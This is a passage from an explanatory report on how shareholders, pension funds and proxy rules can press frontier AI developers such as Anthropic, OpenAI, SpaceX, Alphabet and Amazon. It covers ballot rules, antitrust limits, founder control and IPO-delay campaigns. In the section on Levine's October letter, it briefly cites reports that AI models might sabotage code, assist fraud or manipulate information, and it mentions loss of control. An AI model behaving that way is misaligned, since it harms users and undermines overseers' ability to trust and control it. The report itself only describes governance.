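A last explanation, that investors are making too much money from AI to risk slowing it down, doesn't fit well with what they voted on, because a report on misinformation or data would hardly delay a model. Not all investors are enthusiastic about the spending, either. SOC Investment Group (2026), which works with union-linked pension funds, has drafted a proposal asking Amazon to report what it earns on its AI investments. The group notes that Amazon's capital spending will reach about $220 billion in 2026 and that its free cash flow over the latest twelve months was minus $42 billion. Amazon's shares fell 7% after its third-quarter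 results, and the group blames the drop on spending that was nearly $19 billion above analysts' estimates.

An investor could worry about returns without worrying about safety, or the reverse. If the proposal reaches Amazon's 2027 ballot, the vote will give some idea of how many shareholders will press a developer over AI when their own money is clearly at stake. Amazon tried to exclude seven proposals in 2026, and none of them reached the ballot.

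## Which rules limit investors who want to press AI companies?

American rules restrict BlackRock, which holds about 6% of Alphabet's Class A shares, far more than they restrict a pension fund with a small stake. Since early 2025, regulators have made it riskier for the largest asset managers to push for change. They have also weakened the rule that lets small shareholders put a proposal on the ballot.

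### Getting a proposal onto the ballot

SEC Rule 14a-8 requires a company to include a qualifying shareholder's proposal in its proxy statement. A shareholder qualifies by holding $25,000 of shares for one year, $15,000 for two or $2,000 for three. Without the rule, the shareholder would have to pay to send separate voting materials to other shareholders.

A company may exclude a shareholder proposal about its ordinary business unless the proposal raises a significant policy issue. Under a bulletin the SEC's staff issued in February 2025, the issue must be significant to that particular company. Mueller, Ising and Kim (2025), in *SEC Staff Reinstates Traditional Approach to Interpreting the Shareholder Proposal Rule*, suggest that a gun maker might have to put a proposal on gun regulation to a vote, but a shop that sells guns might not. By that logic, Alphabet would find it hard to exclude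 a proposal on dangerous AI capabilities, while a bank that rents Alphabet's models could do so more easily.

The bulletin is also stricter about micromanagement. A proposal that demands a particular testing method or deadline now risks exclusion, but a vague one risks losing the support of investors such as Norges Bank, which look for a specific gap in disclosure. Asking a company to publish what access it gave outside testers probably avoids both problems.

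Companies can also generally exclude a proposal if shareholders have voted on a similar one in the past five years and gave it too little support. The threshold is 5% after one vote, 15% after two and 25% after three. The request for a report on AI data fell short of 15% at Alphabet in both 2025 and 2026, so Alphabet could probably exclude it in 2027. The count includes the founders' votes, and without them the request would have easily passed 15%. Mueller and colleagues, who advise companies, suggest that a company might let an unpopular proposal go to a vote so that it can exclude similar ones later.

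Companies used to ask the SEC's staff whether they could exclude a shareholder proposal, and companies and shareholders generally accepted the answer. In November 2025 the staff stopped reviewing most of these requests. If a company stated that it had a reasonable basis for exclusion, the staff would send a letter of no objection without checking the claim. In August 2026 the staff stopped sending those letters too, according to the SEC's *Updated Statement Regarding the Division of Corporation Finance’s Role* (2026). A company must still file its reasons at least 80 days before filing its final proxy statement, but the SEC will not reply.

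The lack of SEC staff review may have changed Amazon's ballot. In 2025 the company tried to exclude 12 shareholder proposals. The staff agreed on five, filers withdrew three, and four went to a vote. In 2026 it tried to exclude seven, and none went to a vote. Glass Lewis thinks the effect was significant, though it found no similar change at Alphabet or Meta, which seldom try to exclude proposals.

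Shareholders submitted about 789 proposals across the market in 2026, down 17% from 951 in 2025. *The 2026 Proxy Season* (Zepralka, Perry and Walsh, 2026) found no sign that companies were excluding a much larger share, so most of the fall seems to come from shareholders filing fewer proposals. But AI proposals rose from 18 to 20, and about 90% of those filed since 2024 have reached a vote.

### The plan to abolish the rule

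On 16 September 2026 the SEC proposed to rescind Rule 14a-8. State law and each company's bylaws would then determine whether a shareholder proposal goes on the ballot, and boards can often change bylaws without asking shareholders. Comments closed on 20 November, and the SEC could vote before the 2027 proxy season (McRitchie, 2026, *Lobby Day*). Experts cited in *SEC shareholder proposal changes* (Webb and Gambetta, 2026) said a lawsuit could pause the change.

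The SEC's proposal would also make it harder to win a vote on a shareholder proposal that the company leaves off its voting form. Suppose a fund raises a request for AI testing at the meeting, after shareholders with 80% of the votes have returned that form. The company could cast all those votes against the request, except those of shareholders who had ticked a box to prevent this. To do so, it would have to describe the request in its proxy statement and state how it planned to vote, according to WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes Rescission of Shareholder Proposal Rule and Other Proxy Modernization Amendments* (2026).

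The SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026) argues that Congress never gave the agency authority for the rule, and that the rule leaves the agency making judgements about state law. The practical case for rescission is that after the staff made it harder for companies to exclude proposals in 2021, environmental proposals rose by more than 50% the next year, and many institutions complained that proposals had become less useful. The SEC estimates that abolishing the rule would save companies $39.6 million a year, or about $49,000 per proposal. Its chairman, Paul Atkins, says that the staff's withdrawal "did not create the chaos that many feared", and notes that shareholders filed only six lawsuits over exclusions.

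McRitchie, the shareholder activist who brought the Delaware case against Meta's directors, objects that the SEC counted the costs of proposals but put no dollar value on their benefits. He cites research in which companies' shares rose by an extra 1.3% when a governance proposal passed. That is weak evidence for AI proposals, since none has passed. A better argument for keeping the rule is that proposals cost companies very little and can help boards spot problems early. ESG Dive reports that a coalition including New York State's comptroller wants the SEC to resume its reviews and consider requiring two weeks for talks after a company announces that it will exclude a proposal.

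### Why the largest managers avoid threats

An investor with more than 5% of a listed company's shares must report its stake publicly. Passive investors file a short form, Schedule 13G. Those who want to change or influence control file the longer Schedule 13D, which covers their plans and the source of their money, and must update it within two days of a material change. *Beyond a Mere Technicality* (Esanu, 2026) explains that filing Schedule 13D would be very costly for index managers, because they own more than 5% of many companies. It would also label them as activists, which could harm their relations with management.

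In February 2025 the SEC's staff broadened what counts as influencing control. A manager can still tell Alphabet what it thinks about AI testing and how its views could affect its votes. But it may lose the right to file the short form if it makes its support for directors depend, even implicitly, on Alphabet adopting its recommendation. For example, BlackRock can safely say, "We think outside testing matters, and we consider it when we vote." It would be risky to add, "If you don't publish the results, we'll vote against the chair of your governance committee."

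Some managers cancelled meetings with companies when the guidance came out. Others now meet companies only on request, or mostly listen. A manager could still publish a general policy of voting against directors at any developer that releases a frontier model without independent testing. Applying the policy without bargaining over it would probably be less risky, because the guidance is aimed at pressure on management.

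Mark Uyeda, an SEC commissioner, defends the guidance as a plain reading of the law and says that an investor doesn't lose its passive status just by suggesting an idea to management. Other shareholders also have a reasonable interest in knowing when an investor with 7% of the votes is making demands. But under the guidance, boards may not learn what their largest shareholders want until those shareholders vote against them.

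None of this stops an ordinary pension fund from making threats. Even CalPERS is nowhere near owning 5% of Alphabet.

### Acting together

Funds that act together can lose this freedom, because securities law may treat them as a single shareholder and add up their stakes. If one member of the group is not passive, the whole group has to use the long form. The filers of the human rights proposal at Microsoft face little risk because their combined stake is tiny, but a large index manager that joined them would face more.

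Since 2023 the SEC has said that investors can form a group without an express agreement, depending on the circumstances. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation complains in its *Request for Revised Guidance for Determining “Group” Status of Investors* (2026) that an index fund could therefore be suspected of belonging to a group just for talking to an activist and later voting the same way. It wants the SEC to require evidence of an agreement. For now, a large asset manager may listen to a campaigner explain an AI proposal but give no indication of how it will vote.

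Antitrust law is a more serious obstacle to asking developers to slow down. In November 2024 Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, alleging that the three asset managers had used their stakes in rival coal producers, and their membership of climate groups, to push the producers to cut output, and that this raised the price of coal. The managers denied it. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission filed a brief supporting much of the states' legal argument, and in August 2025 a federal judge let most of the case go ahead. Judges assume at that stage that the allegations are true, so he did not decide whether anyone had conspired.

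The states rely partly on the Clayton Act, which forbids buying shares when doing so may substantially reduce competition. The Act exempts shares bought solely as an investment, but the states argue that the managers lost this exemption by using their shares to influence how the coal companies competed. If the same three managers jointly asked Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon to release fewer or weaker models, a state could bring a very similar case.

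Good intentions would probably not protect investors from antitrust liability. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The US Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. Investors who argue that a race between AI developers is unsafe would be making much the same argument.

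The case for applying antitrust law here is that three firms with stakes in every competitor could seriously harm customers by discouraging competition. But a broad reading could also deter investors from asking for safety measures that leave companies free to compete. The legal risk depends largely on what investors request. Asking each developer to publish its test results does not limit what it sells. Asking each one to delay a model is riskier, especially if the investors pass on what its rivals have promised. The riskiest request is "we want you to pause, and the others will pause if you do", because the investors would then be arranging an agreement between competitors.

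### Advice on how to vote

In his December 2025 executive order on proxy advisers, President Trump accused the firms of promoting "radical politically-motivated agendas" and told the SEC to review its rules on them and consider requiring them to disclose more about their methods and conflicts of interest. The next month, a senior SEC official questioned whether a manager meets its fiduciary duty if it routinely follows a proxy adviser's standard recommendations without its own analysis. Texas passed a law in 2025 requiring proxy advisers to warn clients when a recommendation rests on non-financial grounds, but that August a federal judge temporarily blocked the state from enforcing it against ISS and Glass Lewis.

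Proxy advisers seem to matter. Cooley's *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* (2026) found that social proposals averaged 34% support when ISS backed them and 10% when it did not. Some of that gap must exist because ISS tends to support proposals that investors already like. Critics reasonably ask why two firms that need not own shares should have so much influence. But without affordable advice, many small funds would vote with management.

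Glass Lewis is dropping its standard voting policy, and some managers are turning to in-house AI systems. Campaigners could once reach many investors by persuading two proxy advisers, but they may soon have to approach each investor separately, and they may struggle to learn why an AI system rejected a proposal. The SEC's two policies also work against each other. Esanu points out that if large managers talk less openly with companies, both sides may rely more on proxy advisers, whose influence the government wants to reduce.

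### Texas and the choice of state

If the SEC abolishes Rule 14a-8, where a company is incorporated will matter much more. A 2025 Texas law lets certain listed companies refuse a shareholder's proposal unless the shareholder owns at least $1 million of shares or 3% of the votes, has held that stake for at least six months, and solicits the owners of at least 67% of the voting power. SpaceX, which reincorporated in Texas in 2024, is the frontier AI developer most likely to benefit.

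A large pension fund can easily meet the $1 million test, but a religious order or an individual often can't. Small shareholders file many of the proposals that pension funds later support. Having to solicit other shareholders could be expensive for anyone. Supporters of such thresholds think it unfair that someone with $2,000 of shares can make every other owner consider a pet cause. Opponents quoted by Webb and Gambetta fear a "race to bottom" as states compete to attract companies.

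Reincorporating in another state is easiest for companies that insiders control. Cooley counted ten proposals to leave Delaware for Texas in 2026, up from none in 2025. Since 2024, 88% of proposals to leave for Texas or Nevada have passed, but Cooley estimates that at controlled companies only 30% of the other shareholders' votes were in favour.

### What a fund can still do

A pension fund acting alone can write to Alphabet, publish the letter, and announce that it will vote against a director if it gets no answer. It can also urge other investors to do the same. Jones Day's *How Investors Are Adapting to the SEC's Deregulatory Agenda* (2026) predicts more such campaigns as investors lose other ways to press companies, since directors still have to stand for election.

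The fund can also file a proposal while Rule 14a-8 remains in force. Alphabet dated its last proxy statement 24 April 2026, so the deadline for proposals for its next annual meeting should fall around 25 December. A request for facts about outside testing would differ enough from past AI proposals that Alphabet would struggle to exclude it on the ground that those proposals won little support. If Alphabet left it out anyway, the fund would have to negotiate or sue. *SEC Completes Its Exit from Rule 14a-8 Review* (Keel, May and Pustulka, 2026) reports that six filers did so in the 2026 season.

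Funds can share the cost of research and sign a joint letter about disclosure, as long as each decides its own votes and none passes messages between rival developers about their release plans. A fund whose manager won't press Alphabet can ask to cast its own votes, if the manager offers that option. If a fund thinks all the developers should slow down together, the safest course is to ask lawmakers to require a slowdown, because American courts generally protect joint lobbying, even for a law that would restrict competition.

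## What power do shareholders have when founders or a trust control the company?

At Microsoft and Amazon, every share carries one vote, so shareholders could replace a board whose handling of AI safety they disliked. Outside shareholders in Anthropic, SpaceX and OpenAI could not do this even if they all agreed, and the founders' votes protect the boards of Alphabet and Meta in much the same way. A pension fund that invests in a controlled company has to rely on lawsuits, company records and the company's need for money.

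### Who can outvote whom

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has seats for five trustees with no financial interest in the company, elects four of the seven directors. Shareholders elect the other three in a general vote, which the founders control through a single Class F share that carries 50.1% of the vote. All the Class A shares, the kind the public bought, split the other 49.9%. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that Anthropic warned Class A holders that they generally cannot affect any result "regardless of how they vote".

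Public shareholders could gain influence in two situations. If a majority of the seven founders cannot agree on how to use the Class F share, its votes are split in the same proportion as the public's votes, so the public decides. The share also lapses once the company that holds it has included fewer than three founders for 90 days. Public shareholders could then elect three directors, but the trust would still choose the majority.

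According to Zinner, the trustees appoint their own successors for one-year terms that they can renew without limit. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the trust's designers wrote that a large enough majority of stockholders could act as a check on the trustees. Mowshowitz concludes from the 2026 prospectus that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. If so, the trust is less protected from the people who run Anthropic than from the stock market.

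At SpaceX, which owns xAI, Elon Musk was set to hold 42.5% of the equity and 83.8% of the votes after the listing, according to To Vima's *SpaceX IPO is designed to keep Musk in absolute control*. IR Impact's *Shareholder advocacy group challenges SpaceX governance ahead of blockbuster $1.75 trn IPO* (2026) reports that removing Musk as chief executive would require his own consent. SpaceX has no equivalent of Anthropic's trust.

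The non-profit OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI's business but appoints and removes all the company's directors, so the investors who own the rest cannot replace any of them. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*, explains that an agreement with California's attorney general also lets the foundation's safety committee halt the release of a model, even if it meets OpenAI's safety thresholds. But many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and Sam Altman or a designated alternative normally decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

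### Suing over the public benefit duty

Anthropic and OpenAI are both Delaware public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance profit against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. Anthropic's stated benefit, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), is the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity in the long term. A pension fund could argue that directors who rushed out a dangerous model had failed to balance these interests.

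Only shareholders with enough shares can bring such a suit. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* sets the minimum at 2% of the company or, for a listed company, $2 million of shares if that is less. At Anthropic's closing price of $88.91 on 20 November, $2 million buys about 22,500 shares, which a large pension fund can easily afford. OpenAI is unlisted, so its investors would need the full 2%, or $2 billion of shares for every $100 billion the company is worth.

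Winning would be much harder. Courts treat directors as having done their duty if their decision was informed, disinterested and not so bad that nobody of sound judgement would approve it. Suppose Anthropic's directors learn that a new model could help someone make a pathogen. They read the safety team's report, ask questions and approve a release with filters, which later fail. The fund would probably lose, because a sensible person could have made the same decision. It would have a better chance if the directors had never asked for the test results.

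Even if a suit succeeded, directors would seldom have to pay damages. Unless the charter says otherwise, the law does not treat a failure to balance these interests as bad faith or disloyalty when the director has no conflict of interest, and companies usually protect their directors from damages for breaches that involve neither. A judge could still declare a breach or order the board to reconsider. No court appears to have ruled against a board in a suit of this kind.

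A hedge fund with $2 million of shares could use the same law to sue Anthropic's directors for delaying a model, and the directors would have the same defence. The public benefit duty therefore protects cautious directors more than it helps shareholders challenge careless ones.

Outside shareholders would find it even harder to enforce the rules of Anthropic's trust. According to Sharma, an investor or group needs 10% of the votes to sue, not counting the founders' Class F share and any shares the trustees own. It must have held its shares for at least a year and keep them throughout the lawsuit. About a third of Anthropic's stock has no vote, so 10% of the voting shares would have cost roughly $100 billion at the 20 November price, or about a fifth of everything CalPERS owns.

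### Company records and oversight claims

A shareholder with a single share in a Delaware company can ask to inspect its records for a proper purpose, such as investigating possible wrongdoing. The shareholder needs a credible basis for suspecting wrongdoing, which is a low standard. Since Delaware changed the law in 2025, companies usually have to hand over only formal records, such as board minutes and the papers that directors received, and can keep emails private.

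A pension fund could ask Anthropic for its safety and risk committee's minutes about the break-ins during security tests. Anthropic could reply that an accident in a test is not evidence that directors did anything wrong. The fund would have a stronger case if a journalist reported that managers had released a model without an approval that company policy required. The fund would probably have to keep what it learned confidential, and could not trade Anthropic's shares while it knew something material that the public did not.

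Shareholders often use these records to prepare an oversight claim, known as a Caremark claim after a 1996 case. They must show that directors acted in bad faith, either by making no attempt to monitor a central risk or by knowingly ignoring warnings. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court let a suit go ahead against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The board had no committee or regular process for overseeing food safety.

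In 2021, a Delaware judge let a similar claim proceed against Boeing's directors over the 737 MAX crashes. New York State's pension fund and a Colorado fund for police officers and firefighters led the case. The directors' insurers paid Boeing $237.5 million to settle it, and Boeing agreed to add a director with experience in aviation or product safety. Money from such cases goes to the company, so a fund with 0.01% of the shares would have gained less than $24,000. The board change was probably worth more, but it came after both crashes.

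A frontier AI developer could hardly deny that the safety of its models is a central risk. But Anthropic's safety committee makes it hard to argue that its board had no system for overseeing that risk, so shareholders would need evidence that directors had ignored warnings. Delaware judges are more receptive to such claims when a company has broken the law than when it took a business risk that ended badly, so California's frontier AI law may help shareholders. If a developer failed to report serious incidents to the state, and its board had never asked whether anyone was reporting them, the directors would have a weak defense. *AI Accountability from the Outside In* argues that harm to outsiders can lead to claims against directors, though it considers the details of directors' duties over AI unsettled.

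SpaceX's shareholders have far fewer options. Truth on the Market's *SpaceX and the New Geography of Corporate Governance* (2026) explains that a 2025 Texas law narrowed inspection rights and let companies set a minimum stake, of up to 3% of the shares, for suing directors on the company's behalf. SpaceX chose the full 3%, which was worth about $53 billion at the listing price, according to Deminor's *How SpaceX’s IPO Locks the Courthouse Door on Shareholders*. To reach that threshold, a new investor would have had to buy more than 60% of the shares SpaceX sold in its IPO.

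SpaceX's bylaws also restrict shareholders' claims over their own losses. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* (2026) reports that the bylaws assign every shareholder dispute to a Texas business court and send to arbitration whatever that court cannot hear. Federal law reserves the most important securities fraud claims for federal courts, so those claims end up in arbitration. Shareholders may not sue as a class in any forum, and few would pay for a complex fraud case on their own to recover $200,000.

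Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily* reports that lawyers expect a court challenge and say SpaceX could face an impractical number of separate arbitrations. Truth on the Market is more sympathetic to SpaceX and argues that treating the structure only as a shareholder protection problem is incomplete. Companies can reasonably want clear rules and fewer nuisance suits, but a 3% threshold stops good claims as well as bad ones.

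Anthropic and OpenAI could not copy all of this, because Delaware does not let a company's charter or bylaws bar claims about directors' duties from the state's courts. The table compares the five companies.

| Company | Who elects the directors | Shares needed to sue directors on the company's behalf |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The trust elects four, and a general vote that the founders control elects three | Any number for an oversight claim, $2 million for a public benefit claim |
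| OpenAI | The foundation | Any number for an oversight claim, 2% for a public benefit claim |
| SpaceX | Musk | 3% |
| Microsoft and Amazon | Ordinary shareholders | Any number for an oversight claim. Neither is a public benefit corporation |

### Refusing to buy new shares or bonds

A company receives money when it issues new shares, but not when investors trade existing ones, so a pension fund that sells its Anthropic shares on the stock market takes no money from the company. Refusing to buy shares in an offering could reduce the amount Anthropic raises, but only if enough investors refuse. A fund that passed up $100 million of Anthropic's $81 billion offering would have left about 0.1% of it for other investors to buy. If refusals had lowered the price by 10%, Anthropic would have raised almost $8 billion less.

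SpaceX's listing suggests that this is hard to achieve. The Council of Institutional Investors, whose members include many American pension funds, warned before the IPO that buyers would have "little or no voice" (CII, 2026). SpaceX still raised about $85.7 billion (SpaceX, *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering*, 2026).

Investors have some financial reason to accept founder control. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter on technology companies that have listed in the United States since 1980. Those with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed them by 2.4 points. Founder control may not have caused the difference, since the companies investors most want to own can insist on such control.

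Anthropic will not need to raise money from shareholders again soon. Zinner reports that it expects to keep about $117 billion from the IPO and a concurrent private share sale, well above the $70.7 billion of commitments due in the year after September 2026. But its total commitments are far larger, so it may have to raise more if revenue falls short of expectations. If it does, investors would have more influence than they had in November.

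Lenders get more regular chances to set conditions, because a company has to repay its debts or borrow again. They also have more reason than shareholders to favour caution. A bondholder earns the same interest whether Anthropic's profits double or stay flat, but could lose everything if a disaster bankrupts the company. A long pause would worry bondholders too, since Anthropic needs revenue to pay them. So far, some of the lending comes from a supplier. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes notes that help Anthropic pay for its chips, with interest that accumulates instead of falling due in cash.

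### Terms that private investors can set

Investors in a private company can negotiate rights that ordinary shareholders never get. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), Anthropic's preferred shareholders, mostly early investors, elected one of its seven directors before the company listed. Shareholders now fill that seat in a general vote that the founders control.

The largest funders have negotiated terms that reward growth. Rijo reports that Google could tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. The chipmaker AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of shares as Anthropic installed its chips. Zinner cautions that such rights are not evidence that suppliers have used them to pressure Anthropic. Still, the contracts show that investors can attach conditions to very large sums. An investor could likewise release money only after outside experts had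 tested a model, though none appears to have announced such a term.

OpenAI is the best remaining place to try this. Pension funds usually invest in private companies through an outside manager's fund, and they can negotiate a separate agreement with that manager, called a side letter. It might require the manager to ask OpenAI for its safety test results before buying shares, or let the pension fund opt out of the deal. OpenAI could turn away a demanding investor when others were competing to buy, but it would have to listen more carefully if it was struggling to reach its fundraising target, as it reportedly was in the autumn. Private investors' special rights usually end when a company lists, so a pension fund would need to ask for something that continues after listing, such as a public commitment to outside testing.

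### Does insulation from shareholders make a developer safer?

Shareholders might use their power to make a developer less careful. Most people buy shares to make money, and a board that has just delayed a profitable model would be an obvious target for investors who want faster growth. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company wanted trustees with no financial interest in it, so that they could weigh the public's interests alongside those of stockholders.

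Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of this kind on 30 November 2026, eleven days after the company's shares began trading. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and no incident had prompted the decision. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down on its own.

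Public shareholders could not have stopped the delay, which supports the case for insulating the company from them. But the delay is a weak test, because Anthropic had just raised more than enough money to afford a six-week delay and shareholders do not seem to have resisted. People also disagree about how much the delay achieves. Amodei called it "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) called Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown.

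OpenAI's formal insulation from investor pressure failed in 2023. The board of the non-profit that controlled the company dismissed Altman on 17 November, and investors had no vote on the decision. Altman returned four days later after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors, as Stokel-Walker recounts, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left. Microsoft, the largest investor, had offered to hire Altman and any employees who followed him.

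The episode shows that investors could overturn a safety decision, but not that they did, because an independent review found that the board had acted over a breakdown in trust rather than over safety. Investors without votes can defeat a board if the staff are on their side, because a developer is worth little without its researchers. Anthropic's trustees would face the same problem if they tried to stop a release that most employees supported.

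Founders also have money at stake. Each of Anthropic's seven founders owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth about $21 billion at the 20 November price. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, but each would still keep more than $4 billion. Founder control therefore protects Anthropic from other shareholders' wish for profit, but not from the founders' own. The trustees have less to gain personally, though the founders helped choose the first of them. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

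Fried and Reiter, in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, doubt that this arrangement will work. They object that Anthropic and OpenAI raise billions from investors who want profits and then let "self-appointed" guardians decide how much profit to give up. They find only one earlier example, the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's, whose independent board clashed with its owner, Unilever, and in their view harmed both the investors and the mission. A single case from another industry is weak evidence about AI, but investors who feel cheated may well refuse to fund the next developer with a trust. Fan and Nguyen, who compared the governance of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, would rather have the law require AI startups to set up a safety committee on the board, an approach that would depend less on each founder's design.

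### Which investors gain from which structure?

Investors have more voting power at Microsoft and Amazon, where shares have equal voting rights, but this helps hedge funds that want fewer delays as well as pension funds that want more safety. Suppose Amazon's board held back a model for a year and profits fell. A hedge fund could propose new directors and show the big index managers how much money the delay had cost. A pension fund would have to defend the delay by pointing to a disaster that had not happened. No AI proposal at the four big listed developers' latest meetings won more than 18.4% of the vote, so equal voting currently probably helps investors who want growth more than those who want caution. That would change if the largest managers began to favor caution.

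Neither fund can win a vote at Anthropic. The pension fund can ask for records, try to persuade the trustees and, in extreme cases, sue. The hedge fund can sell its shares and encourage others to do the same. If this lowered the share price, Anthropic would pay more to raise money, and employees who own shares would lose wealth. A profit-minded investor could therefore still do some harm, especially once the cash from the listing runs low.

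At SpaceX, both funds depend on Musk, who has no duty to balance profit against a public benefit. A safety-minded fund gives up its vote and gets no safety mandate in return. At OpenAI, the foundation's safety committee has a mandate and substantial formal authority. Investors' main influence is over the terms of new funding they provide.

On current evidence, a pension fund worried about catastrophic AI risk could reasonably prefer Anthropic's structure to Amazon's and still want to change parts of it. For example, Anthropic could lower the 10% threshold for enforcing the trust without giving anyone a vote on when to release a model. Shareholders have sometimes won changes to founders' privileges by suing. They brought a class action over the special Class F shares of Palantir's founders, and a 2022 settlement led the company to put an amended charter to a shareholder vote. Shareholders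 approved the charter, but the founders kept their Class F shares.

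## What happened when pension funds asked Anthropic to delay its listing?

A company about to sell shares has a reason to listen to possible buyers, even if its founders will control the votes afterwards. In 2026, public pension officials and a union-linked investor group tried to influence two companies before they listed, first SpaceX and then Anthropic. Both companies went ahead with their listings.

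### Three pension officials write to SpaceX

Mark Levine, New York City's comptroller, oversees the investments of five pension funds for teachers, police officers, firefighters and other city workers. In February 2026 he said he would work with state treasurers and use the funds' $310 billion to press American companies, according to *NYC Comptroller on corporate stewardship escalation, Israel bonds re-entry* (2026). He had just pushed Palantir to hold an independent human rights inquiry.

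On 14 May, Levine wrote to SpaceX's executives with Thomas DiNapoli, the New York State comptroller, and Marcie Frost, the chief executive of CalPERS. The three funds or groups of funds they represent had over $1 trillion between them. SpaceX had not yet published its prospectus, so the officials were responding to press reports about a confidential draft. The announcement by the NYC Comptroller (2026) lists four reforms they wanted:

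- one vote per share, or a date on which Elon Musk's extra votes would expire
- a board with a majority of independent directors, and different people as chair and chief executive
- no compulsory arbitration of shareholders' claims
- an independent process for reviewing deals between SpaceX and Musk's other companies

They also asked for a meeting. DiNapoli warned that the reported structure would leave shareholders with "virtually no recourse" over how SpaceX does business. The announcement is only about governance and does not mention AI safety, although xAI was part of the company going public. It also contains no threat to stay out of the offering.

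SpaceX listed the next month with Musk's control of the votes, his veto over his own removal and the arbitration rules in place. Nothing important appears to have changed on control or lawsuits, the officials' main complaints, and the offering still found plenty of buyers.

### A union-linked group goes to the banks

In September 2026, a researcher who had resigned accused Anthropic of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Days later, the union-linked SOC Investment Group urged Anthropic to delay its IPO over safety concerns, as Investing.com reported in *SOC Investment Group urges Anthropic to delay $2 trillion IPO*.

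On 21 October, SOC Investment Group made the same request to Goldman Sachs, one of the offering's underwriters. Underwriters are the banks that help a company set its share price and find buyers. The group also wrote to JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley.

Writing to the banks made some sense because buyers in an IPO can sue the underwriters as well as the company over a material error in the registration statement. A bank's main defence is that it investigated properly, so a letter about safety gives its lawyers one more thing to check. But even a 0.5% fee on the roughly $79 billion Anthropic raised would be about $400 million, and a bank that withdrew would have lost its share to the others.

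By 10 November the group had written to prospective investors with a different request. SOC Investment Group presented the group's letter as a call for caution.

### Levine asks Anthropic to wait

Levine wrote to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 14 October, about five weeks before the company's shares began trading. He appears to have written without DiNapoli or Frost this time. He wanted Anthropic to pause the IPO until it had resolved concerns about governance, safety and the pace of development, according to Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO*.

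Much of the letter used Anthropic's own statements to argue for a delay. Amodei had called for the whole industry to slow its work on the most advanced models, as AFP's *New York City pension fund asks Anthropic to delay IPO* (2026) notes. Levine argued that the same caution should apply to the listing. He also cited Anthropic's reports that its models might sabotage code, help with fraud or manipulate information.

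He argued on financial grounds that a catastrophic safety incident after the listing could badly damage the share price. He thought Anthropic should build governance that matched the risks, including loss of control and misuse, before listing.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it would give METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, "employee-level access" to assess the risks of its models. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic reaches out to NYC Comptroller ahead of its IPO* (2026) reported that by the next day the company had also begun communicating with Levine. Neither side appears to have announced any result from those talks.

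The METR announcement had its origins before the letter. In September, Amodei had proposed that leading developers admit outside auditors, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk had supported the idea. A Chinese-language report, 金融界's *纽约市主计长莱文致信Anthropic首席执行官，要求充分解决AI安全与治理问题前暂停IPO* (2026), describes METR's access as the first step in carrying out that commitment. A company is also unlikely to negotiate such an arrangement in a day. Investors' worries may have made Anthropic more eager to announce it before the IPO, but there is no public evidence of that.

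### Levine's second warning

Levine renewed his call at the start of November, with more emphasis on shareholders' rights. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan covered it in *المراقب المالي لنيويورك يحذر من إضعاف حقوق المساهمين في طرح «أنثروبيك»* (2026). By then the prospectus had shown that the founders would hold 50.1% of the general vote and that a trust would elect most of the board.

Anthropic had been planning extra votes for its founders since at least August, before the first of these letters. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the plan was partly meant to "help insulate them from outside shareholder pressure". Levine was therefore asking the company to reconsider a plan intended partly to protect its founders from pressure by investors like him.

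His two requests could also work against each other. In October he wanted Anthropic to be more cautious, and in November he wanted stronger rights for its shareholders, but stronger voting rights would also help hedge funds that want faster releases. A comptroller who wants both could ask for rights that don't give shareholders a say in when models are released, such as better access to records.

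### What the investors asked for and what they got

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, and they began trading on 19 November. Petitioners were still arguing against the IPO the day before, according to *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (Combs, 2026).

| Request to or about Anthropic | Who made it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Postpone the IPO | SOC Investment Group in September, Levine in October | Refused in practice. The company listed on 19 November |
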